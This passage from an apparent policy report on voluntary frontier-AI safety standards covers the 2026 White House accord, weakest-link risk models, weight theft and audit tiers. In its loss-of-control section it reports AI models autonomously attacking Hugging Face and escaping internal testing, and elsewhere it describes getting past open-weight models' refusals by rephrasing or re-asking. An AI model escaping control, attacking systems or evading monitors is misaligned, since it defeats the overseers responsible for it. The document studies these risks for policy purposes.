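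The framework may also not be fully voluntary. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime". A company that sells to the government, or fears new rules from it, may feel unable to refuse. Its agreement would then be better evidence of the government's power than of how easy the terms were to meet. Outsiders can't check whether a company complies, because they don't know which models it should have submitted.

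### The White House accord of September 2026

The accord of 29 September 2026 is public, and its main text fits on a page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of its wording. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls** monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
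2. **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

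The auditor checks only whether a company's controls work "as intended", and the accord sets no minimum level of safety. A company that decides to tolerate a high risk would presumably pass if its controls enforced that decision. The accord has more layers of checking than the Seoul commitments, but it too lets each company decide how strict its standard is.

The accord also doesn't say who may carry out an audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify who counts as a qualified assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if the accord required them. The objection is still correct, and forest auditors differed widely even when they shared a written standard.

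The accord names no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Rivals have a motive to expose a competitor's failures, but they may learn little about them because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

Rugaber and colleagues report that companies had already promised some of the measures the accord demanded, or were taking them in some form. External testing, for instance, was part of the first commitment in 2023. A company that already had an outside evaluator and a suitable board committee could sign without changing much.

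Trump said on the day of signing that he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement. The job went to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
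|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make the accord more demanding than it was in September, and none of the six companies is known to have left over them. But the dates are mild. Companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are due a month after the auditor's appointment, so a company could choose its auditor before anyone knows what the auditor will check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as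 saying the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, which is weaker than a promise.

Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, seems to have wanted broad membership from the start. He called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to" (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). He circulated the draft before the lunch where the executives signed it, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. But Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, although both had accepted the 2023 commitments on the first day.

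### What the comparison can show

Comparing these schemes can't isolate the effect of strictness on sign-ups, because they differ in too many other ways. The 2023 commitments came from a Democratic administration that described them as a first step towards binding law, while the 2026 accord came from a president who opposed new rules. The EU code helps companies comply with a law, and the Seoul commitments offered mainly goodwill. Models also became far more capable between the first scheme and the last, which changes both how much companies give up by holding back and how much the public presses them to do so. With five schemes and fewer than ten frontier developers, no statistical method could separate these influences.

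The record also leaves out strict schemes that never opened, such as the 90-day federal review. California's and Connecticut's schemes for independent verification haven't started operating, so no frontier developer has yet faced the choice of whether to seek a certificate that an outside verifier could refuse.

Companies have signed most readily when they could decide what level of safety was enough. The 2023 and Seoul commitments both allowed this, and most of the leading American developers joined both. When the EU specified more of the content of its code, Meta did not sign and xAI signed only part of it, even though the EU offered a larger reward.

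Two cases go against this pattern. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the September accord, even though it lets companies set their own level of safety and carries no penalty. Meta and the other leading companies agreed to the federal framework, which lets officials test models before release, a deeper check than anything in the 2023 or Seoul commitments. Government pressure might explain why they agreed. It is harder to explain the absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the accord by the burden of complying, and the reasons may be political or personal. Microsoft, for example, might not have wanted to sign a text written by a competitor.

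In the two AI schemes with any measurements, researchers found evidence for only about half of what companies had promised, even though the promises were vague and companies had helped to shape them. Companies would have done some of that half anyway. Fischer and Lyon's model assumes that every member does exactly what the standard requires, but for these lax schemes, multiplying the requirements by the number of signatories would exaggerate what the pledges achieved, perhaps by a factor of two or more.

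Both measurements also depend on what companies publish. Researchers could count frameworks because companies had promised to publish them, but could learn very little about weight security because companies had made no such promise about it. Compliance with the accord's first deadlines may be no easier to judge. On 31 December, a company will be able to report that it has hired an external auditor whether it gave a demanding auditor full access to its systems or hired a friendly consultant for a week.

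## Which standard lowers catastrophic risk most

Two schemes with the same standard and the same number of members can lower catastrophic risk by very different amounts, depending on how the developers' separate risks combine. Adding the risks up, as in most of the examples so far, is reasonable if each developer might cause its own accident. But if an attacker can choose the developer with the weakest defences, making the others safer lowers the risk very little.

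### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists faced the same problem with public goods, which people share whether or not they helped provide them. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the amount everyone gets isn't always the sum of individual contributions. Sometimes it depends only on the smallest contribution, and sometimes only on the largest.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies these rules to computer security and explains them with a walled city. The wall's strength may depend on the builders' combined effort. If attackers will climb over the lowest point, only the smallest effort matters, which is the weakest-link rule. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, work on the others adds no protection, which is the best-shot rule.

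In Varian's model, each person gains v if the system works and loses c for each unit of effort. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, the person with the highest ratio of v to c does all the work and everyone else free rides. Under the weakest-link rule, where reliability depends on the lowest effort, the person with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is, because nobody gains by doing more than that person. Adding people therefore makes the system more reliable when efforts are summed, since a newcomer may have a higher ratio than anyone so far, and less reliable under the weakest-link rule, since a newcomer may have a lower one.

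A designer can therefore lower catastrophic risk a great deal with a few enthusiastic members when each developer adds separately to the total risk, but has to persuade the most reluctant developer to join when the risk depends only on the least safe one.

Hirshleifer found that people come closer to the ideal under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and Varian shows that identical people can reach it without compulsion. These results offer little reassurance about AI, because developers aren't identical. Also, everyone who benefits from safety in Varian's model contributes to it, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would hurt don't develop AI.

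AI developers don't know how much safety is enough, and that uncertainty does more harm when safety depends on the least careful developer. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which groups had to reach a target level of contributions without knowing exactly what it was. Not knowing the target did particular harm under the weakest-link rule, where the others can't make up for one person's low contribution, but had no effect on contributions when they were added together. Non-binding pledges made groups more likely to reach the target under both rules, especially the weakest-link rule.

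The best-shot rule fits safety research better than it fits safeguards. If one developer finds a reliable way to keep powerful models under control and publishes it, every other developer can use it.

### Five developers and six possible answers

In this example with invented numbers, five developers each start with one unit of risk, and a standard s cuts a member's risk by the fraction s. The highest standards they will accept are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The designer needs to consider only these five levels, because a level in between, such as 0.4, attracts the same members as 0.5 but cuts their risk by less.

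The table shows how many units of risk each standard removes under six different assumptions.

| Assumption | s = 0.1 (5 members) | s = 0.3 (4 members) | s = 0.5 (3 members) | s = 0.7 (2 members) | s = 0.9 (1 member) | Best standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risks that add up | 5 × 0.1 = 0.50 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.20 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.50 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.40 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Willing developers carry most of the risk | 5 × 0.1 = 0.50 | 4.67 × 0.3 = 1.40 | 4.33 × 0.5 = 2.17 | 4 × 0.7 = 2.80 | 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 | 0.7 |
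| Reluctant developers carry most of the risk | 5 × 0.1 = 0.50 | 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.67 × 0.7 = 0.47 | 0.33 × 0.9 = 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Only the riskiest developer matters | 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Equal risks, but safeguards below 0.6 achieve nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.40 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.7 |
| Equal risks, but 80% of the risk removed leaks to outsiders | 0.50 | 1.20 × 0.2 = 0.24 | 1.50 × 0.2 = 0.30 | 1.40 × 0.2 = 0.28 | 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 |

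In the second row, the total risk is still five units, but the most willing developer carries 50% of it, the next most willing carries 30%, and the other three split the rest equally. A standard of 0.7 keeps the two riskiest developers and leaves only 20% of the risk outside the scheme. In the third row, the most reluctant developer carries 50% and the next most reluctant carries 30%. The best standard is then 0.3, which is low enough to keep the developer with 30%. Lowering it to 0.1 would also bring in the developer with 50%, but would remove less risk overall because it would require so little of each member.

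If total risk depends only on the riskiest developer, it starts at one unit rather than five. Any developer that stays out keeps its full unit of risk, so a standard lowers total risk only if all five join, which happens only at a standard of 0.1.

Leakage, the part of members' risk reduction that reappears outside the scheme, changes the equal case in a similar way. At a standard of 0.1 there are no outsiders for risk to leak to, so the scheme still removes 0.5 units. At a standard of 0.5 it removes 1.5 units from members, but if more than two thirds of that leaks, the net reduction is less than 0.5 units.

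A designer may not know which developers carry most of the risk. If the second and third rows were equally likely, a standard of 0.7 would remove 1.63 units of risk on average, and 0.3 would remove 1.08. A standard of 0.3 is the better choice only if the designer is at least 83% sure that the reluctant developers carry most of the risk. No standard removes much risk in that case, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. If the riskiest developers would accept a strict standard, a lax one gives up a much larger reduction.

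Both assumptions can be true at once. If only the riskiest developer matters and safeguards below 0.6 achieve nothing, risk falls only if all five developers join a standard of at least 0.6. Three of them refuse to, so no voluntary standard removes any risk.

### Theft of model weights

Someone who wants to steal a powerful model needs only one copy, and can target whichever developer is easiest to steal from. The risk of theft therefore depends on the least secure developer among those whose models are worth stealing. In mid-2026 that group was small. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, measured how far models could get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% of the available points, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight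 model when its Chinese developer released it in June, scored 21%.

Security at the two leading companies seems too weak to stop a government. RAND, a research institute, has a widely used scale with five levels of protection for model weights. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a state. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December that both companies were at or just below that level, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

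Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact level, but Anthropic had conceded much of the point in its own August risk report. It wrote that its safeguards were not meant to stop state attackers with new kinds of attack, and that no frontier developer meets the standard needed to stop them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* likewise puts frontier companies in general at roughly level 3.

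Each level on this scale stops one more class of attacker, so protection increases in steps. Moving from just below level 3 to level 3 helps a lot against criminals but is almost no help against a government. A standard meant to stop the most capable states would have to be far higher. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out to define the top level, security that could plausibly defeat priority operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

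A modest security standard might change nothing. RAND says the lower levels of its later framework for protecting the research insights behind AI models closely match practices that most frontier developers may already follow. That is uncertain, though, because in 2026 a small Indian security firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). Getting into a company's systems is easier than copying a model's weights, but the break-in suggests that even ordinary defences needed work.

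Theft by states is both a weakest-link problem and a threshold problem, and no standard was useful against that combination in the five-developer example. In practice, the situation is somewhat better because only a few models are worth a government's effort to steal. If the two or three developers with the most dangerous models all had strong enough security, a state would have to settle for stealing a weaker model from someone else. A strict security standard with three members could therefore reduce this risk more than a modest one with 20.

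Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, other developers could copy some of its abilities by collecting its answers to a large number of questions and training their own model on them, a method called distillation. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If one of the four American developers blocked such customers, they could presumably turn to the other three, so a rule against distillation would work only if all four followed it.

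### Misuse of openly released models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines. The British government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who releases such a model can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw it. A person planning an attack will probably download the most capable model available, so one developer's decision to release such a model can undo the restraint of all the others.

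Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from about three months to seven. In AISI's mid-2026 tests of hacking ability, two leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. That gap may have stopped shrinking, because Barry's October test of a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On general ability, Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days on 3 December.

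These measurements compare models that the public can use, and developers may have stronger ones in private. Still, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may be available for anyone to download within about half a year. Open-weight models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 created working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users.

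Partial safeguards on these models do little against a determined user. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to help build an attack and didn't state a malicious purpose. This probably explains why the nonprofit SaferAI saw no refusals on its hacking and biology tasks (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again. Users who run a model themselves can also remove its tendency to refuse.

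AISI nevertheless thinks that combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, including changes to how developers train and audit open-weight models. The surest safeguard is to test a model before release and keep the weights private if the tests show it is too dangerous. But a company whose business depends on publishing its models would find that requirement very hard to accept.

The developers that matter most have been hard to recruit. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Raschka's measure, didn't sign the Seoul commitments. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, signed them under its former name, Zhipu, but hadn't published a safety framework by late 2025. An American scheme that recruited only American developers wouldn't solve the problem. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, so withholding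 it would have left Kimi available. If every Chinese developer had withheld its models instead, attackers could still have used Ergo, which was only about three months behind Kimi.

A strict standard for closed models can delay this kind of misuse but probably can't prevent it. Once an open-weight model is good enough, people blocked from using a closed model can switch to it at little cost. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. AISI describes the gap before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare, so strict safeguards on closed models are worth having if software companies, hospitals and power grid operators use those months to fix their weaknesses.

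### Loss of control of the most capable system

Developers might also lose control of a model that nobody stole or misused. This risk is probably greatest at the companies with the most capable systems, because a model can't escape its developer and stay free unless it is skilled at hacking and planning.

The clearest incidents so far happened at those companies. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, announced an autonomous attack on its systems, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this attack and cases in which Anthropic's models escaped internal testing. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. These incidents show that the leading developers don't yet have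 firm control of their models, but their number is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since most may be trivial and a company that looks harder will find more.

Weaker developers seem to be some way from posing the same danger. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and found that it performed well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. But TechInformed reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, and Moonshot has since released its weights. If open-weight models catch up within months, an ability that makes loss of control a danger at two companies now could make it a danger at ten next year. The risk would stay concentrated in a few companies only if the worst dangers always came from the newest models.

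Loss of control currently looks most like the second row of the table, where the developers that account for most of the risk are also the most willing to join. OpenAI signed or agreed to all five schemes in the previous section. Most of those schemes required little, however, so this is weaker support than it appears. A company that accepts a standard of 0.1 might still refuse 0.7.

It's uncertain whether partial safeguards help. Better monitoring should catch more escapes, so each improvement would help. But a half-effective monitor might be almost worthless against a model skilled enough to evade it. The example suggests that a designer can choose a standard without settling this. If willing developers account for most of the risk, a standard of 0.7 is best whether safeguards work gradually or only above 0.6.

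A strict standard could still fail if it slows its members so much that an outsider overtakes them, as in the race models. Requiring better containment and more monitoring is therefore safer than requiring long delays.

### The case for strict standards at the leading companies

One position is that a scheme should demand a lot from the few frontier developers and less from everyone else. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that frontier models probably need stricter standards than most other AI. They suggest that developers assess a model's risks before training it and avoid large jumps in ability from one generation to the next. Their reasons are that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once many people have access to a model, and models can spread quickly.

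A developer can contain a dangerous model before the weights leave its servers, but it may have no second chance afterwards. Strictness therefore lowers catastrophic risk more when it applies to the few companies that reach each new ability first than when the same strictness comes later, after many companies have it.

The example also favors a strict standard when it is unclear whether the riskiest developers are willing to join. If they are willing, a strict standard removes 2.8 of the five units of risk, while a standard of 0.3 removes 1.4. If they are unwilling, choosing the strict standard by mistake loses less than a third of a unit of risk reduction.

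This position's main weakness is that it relies on what the leaders will accept. They have agreed to many vague requirements and few specific ones, and one refusal could remove a large part of the benefit. The position also does little about open-weight models except buy time. Anderljung and colleagues don't expect the leaders to hold themselves to such standards voluntarily, and want governments to help set and enforce them.

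### The case for modest standards that everyone accepts

Supporters of a modest standard can point to the weakest-link problem. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a strict standard may do no good if that developer doesn't join. This argument is strongest when careful companies lose business to careless ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this can happen to a developer that delays a release for more testing.

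The first safeguards may be both the cheapest and the most useful, but the example assumes that each unit of s is equally valuable. In the study of the 2023 White House commitments, 11 of the 16 companies published no evidence of the promised protections for their model weights. If some of those companies actually lacked basic security, bringing them up to an ordinary level could remove a lot of the risk posed by criminals at low cost.

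Cheap safeguards protect less against the worst dangers. Ordinary security doesn't keep out state attackers, and trained refusals can be removed from a model that anyone can alter. The example also gives this position only weak support. A standard of 0.1 is best when only the riskiest developer matters or when most of the risk leaks, but even then it removes only a tenth of the total risk. A designer who believed either assumption would have good reason to look for something better than a voluntary scheme.

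### The case that no voluntary standard is enough

Anderljung and colleagues call self-regulation an important first step and accept that voluntary certification may go some way towards making developers comply. But they think this is unlikely to be enough unless governments can penalise developers that fall short, or require a licence to release a frontier model. Several contributors to their paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though contributors didn't necessarily endorse all of it.

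Varian's model shows why compulsion helps most when safety depends on the weakest link. The developer that cares least about safety then sets the level for everyone, and a better certificate for the others doesn't persuade it to do more. In the model, making every developer pay for whatever harm it causes works when their efforts add up, but in the weakest-link case a court generally has to define a required level of care and charge only the developers that fall below it. A law can set such a level for developers that would never have volunteered to meet it.

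Expert opinion also supports this view, though less strongly than it may seem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk and concluded that relying on developers' voluntary action alone is insufficient. For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned primary responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies as well as frontier developers. They expected cost-effective precautions by companies and governments to reduce every risk, but even with those precautions they put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. These are judgements about events that have never happened. They also suggest that cost-effective precautions wouldn't be enough even if governments took part, so they support strictness at least as much as they support compulsion.

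*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for compulsory insurance on similar grounds. It claims that competing AI companies mostly put off dealing with catastrophic risk, and that the minimum safeguards insurers require would probably improve safety at the least careful ones. Compulsory insurance, unlike a certificate, wouldn't depend on those companies wanting to join.

The best reply is that laws have limits too. No American law can make Moonshot keep its weights private, and a statute that passes in two years does nothing about a model trained this winter. A voluntary scheme can start sooner and sign up companies from several countries, as the Seoul commitments did. This justifies having a voluntary scheme in the meantime, provided it doesn't hinder legislation, but it doesn't show that the scheme would be enough.

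### False confidence, delayed law and groundwork for law

A lax certificate could increase risk if customers and officials trust it and stop doing their own checks. Suppose those checks would catch 20 of every 100 dangerous faults. A lax scheme makes each certified company slightly safer and prevents ten of the faults, but if the checks stop, 90 faults get through instead of 80.

It could also delay a law that would have done more. Suppose that developers create one unit of risk a year and that a law due in T years would remove a fraction ℓ of it. A voluntary scheme removes a smaller fraction v straight away but makes the law late. The scheme does more harm than good if the delay is longer than

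vT / (ℓ − v)

If the law would halve the risk starting in two years, and a lax scheme removes 10% of the risk until the law takes effect, then delaying the law by six months cancels the scheme's benefit. A stricter scheme that removes 30% is worthwhile unless it delays the law by more than three years. However, a strict scheme might delay the law for longer, because legislators would see less need for the law.

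There is little direct evidence that AI schemes have had either effect. The pledges of 2023 and 2024 didn't stop California, Illinois or Connecticut from passing laws about frontier AI. Congress has passed no comparable law, but the political obstacles were large enough to prevent one even without the pledges. The danger may be greater with an official certificate than with a pledge, since a certificate gives legislators something definite to cite when they argue that nothing more is needed.

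Early schemes might instead bring a law forward. In the same example, a lax scheme that removes 10% would reduce risk by 0.2 units over the two years if it had no effect on the law. If experience with the scheme helped legislators act six months sooner, the reduction would double to 0.4 units.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, makes a similar argument about SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to check that evidence. The report calls the law a critical first step that will inform later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have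 already adopted similar frameworks.

SB 53 is compulsory, so it isn't direct evidence about voluntary schemes. But AI companies first adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so legislators could see what one looked like before they required it. A voluntary standard might also help courts define how much care to expect, and Varian's weakest-link case needs that definition.

The same history shows the risk of starting with a lax standard. Companies chose their own safety limits in the voluntary frameworks, and they still do under the law. If legislators copy what companies already do, a weak scheme may bring the law sooner but also make it weaker. A scheme is more likely to improve later law if it requires members to publish what they tested, what went wrong and which safeguards failed, because legislators can then see where a stricter rule would help.

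## Tiers, rising standards and conditional pledges

A scheme can hold different developers to different standards. In the earlier example of five developers with equal risks, the best single standard removes 1.5 units of risk, while holding each developer to the highest standard it would accept removes 2.5. It is hard to find out what each one would accept, and to stop the willing ones from asking for easier terms. Different standards don't help if only the riskiest developer matters, because the most reluctant one still cuts its risk by just a tenth.

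### Different terms for different members

Gilligan (2004) argues in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that strictness conflicts with wide membership in a treaty only when every member must accept the same terms. Suppose two countries that share a sea want to cut pollution sharply and a third doesn't. Any common limit the third would accept has to be loose for all three. But the third country only wants to keep its own pollution high, and gains nothing if its neighbours pollute more. All three can therefore be better off if the first two promise deep cuts and the third a small one.

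In Gilligan's model, one country proposes a separate limit for each member, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited country agrees. In one example, without a treaty, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would emit 2.

| | Proposer | Each of three others | Heaviest polluter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the heaviest polluter | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
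| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

When the heaviest polluter joins, three of the other countries cut more than they otherwise would. They gain so much from its cut that they accept tighter limits in return.

Gilligan's real cases fit the argument. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let countries have different limits. When it took effect in 1989, its members accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of those chemicals. Europe's monetary union had to have a single money supply, and governments did argue about leaving some countries behind. These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the conflict does appear when a group of countries makes its first trade agreement, because large groups disagree more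 about how far to go. They expect no such conflict in follow-up agreements.

The main drawback for AI is that separate terms reward reluctance. In the table, the heaviest polluter cuts its emissions by a third, while three of the others cut theirs by 89%. Gilligan assumes that everyone knows what each country wants, but an AI developer could exaggerate its dislike of a requirement and get lighter terms, even if that developer accounts for most of the risk.

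Negotiating separately also takes effort. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* describes both options as wasteful, because identical terms ignore differences in members' costs and tailored terms require many more negotiations. With fewer than ten frontier developers, a sponsor could probably manage the negotiations, so exaggeration is the bigger worry.

### How a low tier weakens a high one

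A tiered scheme publishes a few levels of certification and lets each developer pick one, so nobody has to negotiate. LEED, the green building label, has four levels: Certified, Silver, Gold and Platinum.

Fischer and Lyon (2016), in *A Theory of Multi-Tier Ecolabel Competition*, study when tiers do more good than a single label. Their model has two kinds of firm, one with low costs of improvement and one with high costs, and each firm's cost rises with the square of the standard. Let A be the strictest standard that low-cost firms would accept if it were the only label. If the sponsor also offers a low tier at standard L, the strictest top tier that low-cost firms will choose is

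A − L

Each increase in the low tier's standard forces an equal decrease in the top tier's. When the strict label is the only one, low-cost firms take it as long as they don't lose money. Once there is a low tier, they can meet its standard cheaply and make a profit, so they will drop down unless the top tier is at least as profitable.

For example, suppose low-cost firms would accept a single standard of up to 0.9, and high-cost firms up to 0.3. A low tier of 0.3 then limits the top tier to 0.6. The table gives the total improvement from ten firms.

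| Low-cost and high-cost firms | Strict label only (0.9) | Two tiers (0.6 and 0.3) | Lax label only (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 and 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 and 7 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

Two tiers do better than the strict label only when more than half the firms have high costs and low-cost firms would accept a much stricter standard than high-cost firms. If low-cost firms would accept only 0.5, for example, and the low tier were set at 0.3, the "top" tier could be no stricter than 0.2.

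For catastrophic risk, the value of tiers depends on each group's share of the risk, not its number of firms. Tiers are worthwhile if reluctant developers account for most of the risk. If willing developers account for most of it, as seems likely for loss of control, an easy tier would add members but reduce the scheme's effect.

Fischer and Lyon find that when an environmental group and a rival industry association both offer tiered labels, the tiers settle at the levels most profitable for each kind of firm, and the environment is less well protected than if the group had the only label. The published version, *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2019), finds that this still holds when new producers can enter the market.

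The model assumes that buyers understand the tiers. Fischer and Lyon suggest that many real labels have only one tier because shoppers are easily overwhelmed by choice. A large company buying AI could probably understand four tiers.

### Assurance levels for AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, the most detailed set of tiers for frontier AI. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits.

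| Level | What the auditor does | Rough cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Tests several versions of a model over weeks or a few months, with some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Spends months on systems and company practices, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests | $1 million or more | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
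| 3. High | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Checks hardware and makes unannounced inspections, using several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

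These levels describe how deeply an auditor looks, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could complete a level 3 audit and conclude that the developer is dangerous. A certificate therefore needs to state both the level and the finding, and whoever runs the scheme still has to decide which findings count as a pass.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even several million dollars is little to a company that spends billions on AI, so a developer that refuses a deeper audit is more likely to object to the access auditors would need than to the cost. Level 1 requires little that is new, since Fortune (2026) describes it as similar to the outside evaluations AI labs already use. If customers hear only that a company "passed an audit", a developer has no commercial reason to go beyond level 1. Desai similarly warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question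 for an endorsement of the whole system.

Leading developers may be willing to accept more. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that chief executives of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. But much depends on questions it leaves open, such as how long evaluators stay and what they may disclose.

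In July 2026, *Closing the AI Trust Gap* proposed tiers with a different purpose. The base tier would use evidence that many responsible companies already collect, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher tiers would require progressively stronger evidence that an AI system benefits people. That evidence could help a hospital choose software, but proof that a model has improved patients' access to care is almost no help in judging whether someone could use it to build a weapon.

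The proposal also takes LEED as a model because a building can earn a certificate without scoring perfectly on any one measure. A similar points system for frontier AI would need a separate minimum for each serious danger, because it would be dangerous to let a developer make up for poor protection of its model weights by being very open about its test results.

### A legal minimum with a voluntary level above it

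A law can set the lowest tier for everyone and leave a voluntary scheme to certify developers that do more. *The Economics of Certifying the Environmental Friendliness of Products* (Vertinsky and Zhou, 1999) models this for an industry with two firms. The government either requires both firms to meet a single environmental standard, or sets a compulsory minimum and offers a voluntary certificate for a higher level. The firms then choose their products' other qualities, and finally their prices.

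With two levels, the best legal minimum is lower than the best single standard, and the voluntary level is higher. One firm can serve customers who care most about quality, and the other can sell a cheaper product to the rest. The difference between the products also weakens price competition, so fewer people buy either product. In the model's formulas, if the better product has twice the overall quality, 57% of customers buy it, 29% buy the other and 14% buy nothing. If it has four times the quality, 20% buy nothing.

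Vertinsky and Zhou find that adding the voluntary level makes society better off only in some circumstances. Their result is also a poor argument for lowering a legal minimum in AI, because although customers in the model may value responsible behavior, the model leaves out harm to everyone else.

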